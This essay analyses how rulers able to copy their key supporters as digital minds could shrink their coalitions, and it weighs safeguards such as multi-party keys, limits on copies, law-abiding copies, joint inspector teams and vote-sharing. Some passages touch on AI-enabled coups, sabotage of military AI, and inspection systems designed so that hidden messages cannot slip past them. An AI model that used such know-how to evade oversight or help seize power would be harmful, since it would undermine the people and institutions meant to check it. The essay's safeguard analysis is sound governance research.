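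Von Knebel finds little support for the idea that privately owned weapons restrain rulers. Across the world, heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. Libyans had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but in 2011 they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the idea reply that armed citizens can restrain a ruler without winning, by making repression harder. Von Knebel nevertheless concludes that fear of removal was probably not the main force behind modern democracy.

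That conclusion may be too strong. Von Knebel sets revolutions aside and concentrates on changes that leaders began or helped along, so the cases in which revolt mattered most are largely missing. Even some of the cases he includes suggest that leaders feared revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Carvalho accepts the view that European elites gave up wealth and power to avoid riots and strikes, so a city full of angry workers could frighten rulers even if a peasant with a musket may not have.

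Von Knebel gives more weight to mass armies. Rulers who needed many willing soldiers could raise them more easily by offering political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. War also required higher taxes, and taxpayers asked for a vote in return. Automated weapons would remove much of the need for soldiers. Copies flying drones might also reduce that need, but copies of a general would not do so alone, since a general needs someone to command.

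Political rights can outlast the need that helped produce them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers. By then voters, parties and courts could defend the franchise for their own reasons. A ruler whose copied supporters already ran the police and the ministries might meet much less resistance to restricting the vote.

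Von Knebel's other main explanation is the demand for educated workers in the late nineteenth century. Schooling made countries richer, so elites had a reason to support it. But a factory owner who paid for schools would have waited decades for a return, most of which would have gone to other people. The explanation is therefore more convincing for a ruler, who taxes every factory, than for any one industrialist. Copying could weaken the ruler's reason to support schools, because a ruler with an engineer's scan file would not have to wait for a child to grow up.

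The evidence is divided on whether free societies are more inventive than repressive ones. Some people hope that they are, and that repressive states would therefore fall behind. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, and others that found no such link. Even if the link is real, it may depend on human inventors who need to speak and travel freely. Copies of one inventor would be easier to isolate, although relying on them could also greatly narrow the range of ideas.

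### Rival states and people who leave

Competition between states has given rulers a reason to invest in their people, as the history of mass armies and of East Asia's schools suggests.

With copies, the same competition could work against the public. Suppose two rulers start with economies of equal size, both run almost entirely by copies. One reinvests everything in machines and doubles his output every year. The other spends a fifth of his income on pensions and hospitals, so his output grows by 80 per cent a year. After ten years the first economy is nearly three times as large as the second. If the second ruler fears an attack, he may cut pensions and hospitals to keep up. Real growth would slow as good sites and materials ran out, and a ruler with nuclear weapons might not need to keep pace. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that similar pressure will push governments to give AI more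 power than they would otherwise choose.

Foreign powers can also restrain a ruler deliberately, as campaigners and governments abroad eventually did with Leopold. They would have the most leverage over a ruler who depended on them for machines. Carvalho warns that American AI companies could cut off other countries' access to artificial workers, which would amount to a national strike. A ruler who rented his copies from a foreign company would face the same danger. In selectorate terms, the company would be an essential supporter from outside the selectorate, and it might care more about minerals or military bases than about how he treated his people.

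Carvalho recommends that democracies build their own AI systems so that no foreign supplier can coerce them. This makes sense for a democracy, but in an autocracy, independence from foreign suppliers would also remove a foreign government's best way to demand better treatment for the population.

Rivals with their own copies could also intervene at less risk to their own citizens. That might deter some atrocities, but it would make aggression less risky for the aggressor too. This protection requires a rival, and *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a single power dominating the world would face no outside threat. A well-meaning ruler of such a power could also spend on the public without falling behind a rival.

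Ordinary people can sometimes restrain a ruler by leaving. In the tax example above, suppose leaving is easy, so each percentage point of tax reduces output by $4 billion instead of $2 billion. The ruler's best rate then falls from 50 per cent to 25. Rulers who need workers may respond by stopping them from leaving. East Germany lost more than two and a half million people, many of them young and skilled, before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

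A ruler whose copies did the work would not need to stop people from leaving. He might be glad to see them go, since he would face fewer complaints and their land would remain. If scanning no longer killed the original, even an engineer could emigrate without depriving him of her skills, because he would still have her copies. Emigration would no longer put pressure on the ruler. It could still save those who left if another country accepted them, but countries that no longer needed workers might be less willing to do so.

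The owners of copies would be in a much stronger position. Von Knebel describes research suggesting that governments tax wealth less heavily when its owners can move it abroad. Data centres are hard to move, but a scan file can cross a border in minutes and run on someone else's hardware. A ruler who taxed privately owned copies would have to compete with other countries for their owners, and might cut public services to offer those owners lower taxes. If he owned the copies himself, he would not have to compete, but he would also have one fewer group whose departure he feared, which would leave people outside his coalition less protected.

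### A ruler with nothing to fear

The most hopeful argument about such a ruler is that he would have no reason to be cruel. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about one person in command of an obedient superintelligence, argues that people do most of their harm under pressure. Leopold II brutalized the Congolese because he wanted rubber. Russian nobles exploited their serfs most harshly when the nobles faced ruin. Many of the deaths under twentieth-century dictators came from famines that followed bad decisions and false reports. A ruler who was safe, rich and well informed would have none of these motives or excuses, and he might become kinder over decades.

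Generosity would also be cheap. If Karsia's president had $1 trillion a year to spend as he liked, 1 per cent of it would give each of the country's 10 million adults $1,000. Keeping that money would not improve his own standard of living. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, but acknowledges that almost nobody has studied the question and that the estimate rests on little evidence.

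One reader of the essay thought its history proved the opposite. The reader argued that if nobles mistreated serfs whenever it brought them a small profit or a moment's pleasure, they cared very little about other people, and wealth would not have changed that. The writer answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler who could produce anything. But even a very rich ruler might want a valley for a reservoir or a city's electricity for a grand project. Whether he took either would depend on how much he cared about the people living there, and caring a little might not be enough.

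80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect less from such a ruler than from an average person. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. And someone who starts with good intentions will sometimes find other people's interests inconvenient, with nothing to stop him from ignoring them. But a ruler who is certain of keeping power has no rational need to censor or torture anyone, though he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours also allows that a decent person might reluctantly take power to prevent something worse, but does not think this likely.

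Copying might make the selection of rulers worse. Holding together a coalition of generals and governors required some ability to compromise, but someone who needed only an expert's scan file and a few operators could gain power without it.

A ruler with copied advisers would also hear fewer objections. The hopeful essay relies on a superintelligent adviser that would tell the ruler the truth unless he explicitly asked it not to. Copies of human advisers would have more reason to flatter him, because he could shut them down. Even without threatening them, he would soon have a council that agreed with him if he ran twenty copies of an economist and kept the three whose advice he liked best. He might sincerely believe that he had chosen the wisest. The essay mentions a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output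 collapsed. A council chosen for agreeing with the ruler could fail to challenge a similar promise.

Selectorate theory does little to predict which of these rulers a country would get. It assumes that a ruler puts survival first, which works well while he is at risk of losing office, because generous and greedy rulers must both buy enough support to survive. Once he is safe, the theory can still estimate his discretionary revenue, but not how he will use it. The model predicts that a ruler who needs nobody will spend nothing on the public because it also assumes that he keeps whatever he does not have to spend.

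Very few rulers have been safe enough to test that assumption, and a ruler who copies his supporters might not be either. As long as he worried about his operators or a foreign hacker, the theory's usual predictions would apply, and he would have a reason to hoard money and watch people closely. If he were completely safe, his conduct would depend much more on his character. The range of outcomes would then extend to both better and worse extremes, because nobody whose support he needed could object.

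Death has always limited how long the worst rulers could stay in power. Olson thought that hereditary rule could make kings more careful with their countries, because they wanted to leave something to their children. A ruler who had himself scanned could hope to govern indefinitely, which might make him plan further ahead but would also fix one person's prejudices in place. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. However, the scanned ruler would also have to run on a machine, and its operators could switch him off as easily as any of his copies.

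## Keeping more people essential to the ruler

Nobody can guarantee a ruler's character, so most proposals for restraining a ruler who can copy his key supporters try to maintain the number of people who can refuse him. His current supporters are the obvious people to defend such rules, because they can still remove him. Whether they would defend them depends on how they would fare in a smaller coalition.

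### What supporters want

The table uses the earlier spending model, with revenue of $1 billion, a selectorate of 10,000 and a ruler who commits to a lasting policy. On its satisfaction scale, someone with no public projects scores 1 with private pay of $1 million a year and 2 with $4 million.

| Coalition (W) | Satisfaction of a member | Satisfaction of someone outside |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8.31 | 0.06 |
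| 30 | 2.89 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 5,000 | 2.20 | 2.07 |

Coalition members do best when the coalition is tiny. As it grows, they share the private money with more people, and they are worst off at about 325 members. Beyond that size, further growth helps them because the loyalty norm weakens and the ruler has to spend more to keep them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same dip in their 2002 model and use it to explain how a king and his court can come to disagree over the court's size. While the court is small, both want to keep it small. If it grows past the turning point, the courtiers gain from admitting more people, but the king loses.

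The 300 supporters in the table would therefore gain if the coalition grew to 3,000. But when a coalition has fewer than about 60 members, they are better off than they would be in any larger one, so once a ruler has shrunk his coalition that far, the people who could force him to enlarge it no longer want to.

### Three hundred supporters and thirty places

Suppose the ruler tells his 300 supporters that he will copy 30 of them, keep those 30 as his coalition and drop the other 270. Suppose also that scanning no longer kills the original, so the 30 can enjoy their reward.

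If all 300 supporters are equally likely to remain essential, each has a 10 per cent chance of 2.89 and a 90 per cent chance of 0.18. That averages 0.45, about a quarter of the 1.70 each has now. If the ruler sets policy afresh each year, the average is 0.65, compared with 1.96 now. All 300 should resist before the copies start work, because afterwards the ruler can ignore 270 of them.

If the 30 know who they are, they have good reason to help the ruler and keep the plan quiet, because their satisfaction will rise from 1.70 to 2.89. The other 270 can still bring him down if they find out in time, so he would like every supporter to believe they are on the list. A supporter who puts his own chance of being on it above 56 per cent expects to gain, so the ruler could privately reassure all 300 and go ahead with their support. The supporters could expose the trick by comparing what he told each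 of them, which is one use of the kind of court that Myerson describes.

Rapid growth would weaken supporters' resistance to the plan. If copying raised revenue 14-fold, supporters would get as much on average from the gamble as they have now. If it raised revenue 86-fold, even someone certain to be dropped would be no worse off. Supporters who believed Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks might therefore accept the plan. They would then have to trust the ruler to share the gains as the model predicts, even though they could no longer remove that ruler.

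If the 30 also expect the ruler to cut the coalition again soon, from 30 to three, each faces a 10 per cent chance of getting 8.31 and a 90 per cent chance of getting 0.06. The average is about 0.9, roughly half of what they have today. A supporter who foresaw this should oppose the first cut even if he would be one of the 30.

### When a group dares to expel its members

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents a model in which the fear of being expelled next is central. Each person has some power, such as a number of troops. Any group with more than half of the total power can permanently expel everyone else. Those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power, and none of them can make a binding promise not to expel anyone else.

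In this model, two people can't share power for long, because the stronger expels the weaker. If A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, however, all three can stay in power. A and B could together expel C, but B would then expel A, so A refuses. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason. In general, a group is stable if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the others and stable itself.

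If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins them, he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody would be safe in a group of three with him. The original three have a combined power of 12 and know they are safe together, so they expel him. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three expel the weakest, because they form a safe group without him.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to the Soviet Politburo. In their example, Stalin has a power of 20 and his colleagues have 3, 4, 5 and 10, and all five are safe together. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria, with 10, became the strongest member. His colleagues overthrew him within four months, and he was tried and executed. Acemoglu and colleagues invented the numbers to fit the story, and they say that real Soviet politics was much more complicated. But the example shows how one death can make everyone else unsafe.

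When members have roughly equal power and a majority can expel the rest, only groups of certain sizes are safe: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each one more than double the previous size. A group of 300 would expel 45 members and stop at 255, while a group of 30 would stop at 15. Adding or removing one member makes any safe group unsafe.

A member could use copying to upset such a balance. If the 5 in the group of three ran enough copies of himself to raise his power above 7, he could expel both of the others. They might foresee this and expel him first, but the 4 could then expel the 3. Copies could also make purges easier to organise. The 3 refuses to join a purge because he fears being the target of the next one, but a copy that didn't mind being deleted wouldn't have that reason to refuse.

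### Sharing the keys

A rule can keep the coalition large only if it creates or protects people whose refusal would stop the ruler. Forethought proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes of plan would need more approvals, and a court might also have the power to veto unlawful orders. A state could apply the same rule to making and running copies of a general.

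Cryptography can keep more people essential to the ruler. Engineers can split the key to a general's scan file among five people so that any three of them can open it. The ruler then needs the consent of three holders, and any three can block him by refusing. However, their consent gives them little power once the copies are running, so the copies would have to stop at the end of each month unless the holders renewed their permission. Before renewing it, the holders could compare the file's digital fingerprint with one taken at the time of the scan to check that nobody had altered the file.

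A ruler could buy off five people, so adding a handful of key-holders would change who shared the money without doing much for the public, as with the ruler who needed three of the only five experts. Giving the keys to people who depend on many others, such as members of a parliament who have to win elections, would help more.

The holders could enforce this rule themselves as long as the copies couldn't run without them. A ruler who no longer needed them for anything else might arrest them, keep a secret copy of the opened file or order his engineers to remove the monthly stop. Dividing custody of the computers would make this harder. If three institutions each guarded a data centre, the ruler would have to overcome three sets of guards, and no single operator could sell the whole state to a challenger. A foreign custodian would be harder to arrest but might use its veto to get mining rights.

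Forethought also tentatively suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down a domestic uprising. If the ban covered drones flown by copies, it would keep thousands of soldiers essential, far more than any system of keys would. Those soldiers would also enforce the ban. But a ruler who used copies for all his foreign wars could let the human army shrink until it was too weak to enforce it.

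### Choosing whom to copy

A state could also limit the number of copies of each person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits under a quota or by making parents put up enough money to support each child.

With a limit of 100 copies per person, Karsia's 100,000 copies would need 1,000 originals instead of four. The coalition would be that much larger only if the president needed all 1,000. If copies of 30 originals hold every post from which he could be overthrown, the other 970 are only workers. Some might serve as spares, which would make the 30 easier to replace and so cheaper to keep loyal. A limit would be more effective if it applied to particular posts, for instance by allowing each original to command only one unit near the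 capital.

Enforcing a limit on copies would require someone to count them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe a digital mind that could inspect everything on a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. They add that threats of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves, so the law might have to punish whoever created them. If the ruler had created them and they had replaced his police, no court in the country could punish him. Enforcement would then depend on foreign governments, which could refuse to sell him chips.

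Rival groups could instead choose who is copied. In Karsia, the governing party, the opposition and the provinces might each pick an officer, and each officer's copies would command a third of the drones. Forethought similarly proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer could sabotage enough of it to stage a coup.

The model of expulsions suggests having three forces rather than two. With two, the stronger would defeat the weaker, while three of roughly equal strength would each have reason to leave the others alone. This arrangement would need no outside enforcer, so it could last even if the ruler no longer needed anyone else. But if a hacker disabled one of the forces, the other two would no longer be safe from each other.

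Three commanders could also agree to share the treasury. The illustrative model predicts almost no public spending with a coalition of three, and a balance of power between the three would not change that. The public would benefit only if each commander answered to a large group that could replace him.

### Copies that obey the law

Forethought wants developers to train government and military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. A copy of a person would already have that person's character, so a state would instead have to find people to copy who already behave this way. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops not to cross the bridge to South Korea's parliament, might be a good candidate.

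Law-abiding copies restrain a ruler only if he can't change the law alone. If he can rule by decree, they will carry out his decrees because those are lawful. But if he needs a majority in parliament and has only a narrow one, each of its members can demand something in return for their vote. The copies make the legislators' formal power real, because they won't act without a valid law.

They would also need someone to settle what the law meant. Forethought points out that soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed all the powers of government. AI systems trained to defer completely to a court might obey it, and the judges could then stage a coup. Copies of a sensible officer might notice that something was wrong, but different officers would refuse to obey at different points.

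In this case the copies would be the enforcers, and they would keep refusing illegal orders whether or not the ruler still needed anyone else. The ruler could most easily get around them by switching them off and starting copies of someone less scrupulous, so this safeguard depends on who holds the scan files. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a larger version, in which most digital minds are contented and want to preserve the rights of humans. A ruler would find it much harder to replace a whole population than a few hundred officers. But copies could also preserve a bad constitution as faithfully as a good one.

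### Inspectors who can raise the alarm

Shulman imagines joint teams inspecting two rival countries, but such teams could also work within a single country. The government, the opposition and the courts would each supply a copy to a team in every data centre. In Shulman's design, the team runs inside a program whose code anyone can check, and all its members see the same sensor data. Their alerts to the outside world must be short and public so that nobody can hide messages in them, and regular resets keep the inspectors from taking secrets back to the side that sent them.

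Each side would have to trust the software. The "treaty bots" that Bostrom and Shulman discuss, which are AI systems that enforce agreements, raise the same problem. If both sides build the system together, the more skilled one might hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could build it and let the other inspect it, but may not be able to build one good enough. An opposition party with a few programmers would be the less skilled side against a government with thousands of copied engineers.

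Inspectors add to the ruler's essential supporters only if someone can act on their warnings. The key-holders could do so by refusing to renew the copies' monthly permission unless every inspector on the team gives a clean report. Between countries, the other government does the enforcing. The ruler doesn't have to need that government's support, as long as he has reason to fear it. Inspection is therefore likely to work better between two states of similar strength than between a ruler and his own opposition.

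### One vote for each original

Elections produce the largest coalitions, but copying would make it easy to add votes for one side. If every running copy had a vote, Karsia's 100,000 copies could reverse any result closer than 1 per cent in a country of 10 million voters. Another ten million copies would outvote all the humans. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their production or give up one person, one vote.

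Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Dearnaley prefers this rule, and in *3. Uploading* an original who survives the scan also shares the vote. Karsia's 100,000 copies would then have four votes between them, or 1/25,000 of a vote each. The president would gain nothing by making more copies and would still have to win over about five million people.

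This would be hard on copies that had lived apart for decades and no longer agreed with one another. The alternative is to give every copy a vote, but one reply to *Ideas wanted* objects that this would require severe limits on how many copies people could legally make. It describes a huge majority of copies without votes as one likely outcome. A compromise would be to give each copy a full vote after, say, ten years of living separately, but a ruler could get around this by making copies ten years before he needed their votes.

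Giving copies more votes might not give them more influence over the ruler. A secret ballot protects voters because nobody can check how they voted, but the operators of a copy's hardware could read its mind or run a test copy to see how it would vote. The ruler could then delete any that would vote against him. Copies could vote freely only if they ran on machines he did not control.

A shared vote keeps millions of humans essential, as long as a ruler who loses an election has to leave office. If copies loyal to him make up the police and the army, he can ignore the result. Dearnaley wants a trustworthy AI legal system, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest emulation, to enforce the law. It might well be able to remove a president, but whoever could alter it or switch it off would then hold the power meant for the voters, so the state would have to divide control of it too.

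### Acting before anyone knows who will be copied

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, partly because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. Other powerful people could resist the removal of a safeguard that protected them, and a leader would find it harder to justify removing one that had few downsides. A government also can't on its own change the terms of a contract with an AI company, although a ruler who owned the machines would have no such contract.

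Forethought's most general argument is that before anyone knows who will be able to seize power, nearly everyone has an interest in preventing it. For example, while the 300 supporters all have the same chance of being dropped, they would all gain from a rule that required their consent to any copying. Once the ruler has chosen 30 of them to scan, those 30 may want to block the rule. The best time to adopt it would therefore be before the ruler has chosen anyone, and certainly before the coalition has shrunk below about 60.

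A careful ruler might drop 30 people at a time instead of announcing such a large cut. In the model, the satisfaction of the 270 who survived the first round would rise by only about 0.3 per cent. They would have good reason to defend the 30 who were dropped, since any of them could be among the next 30. But each might prefer to let someone else take the risk of speaking up first.
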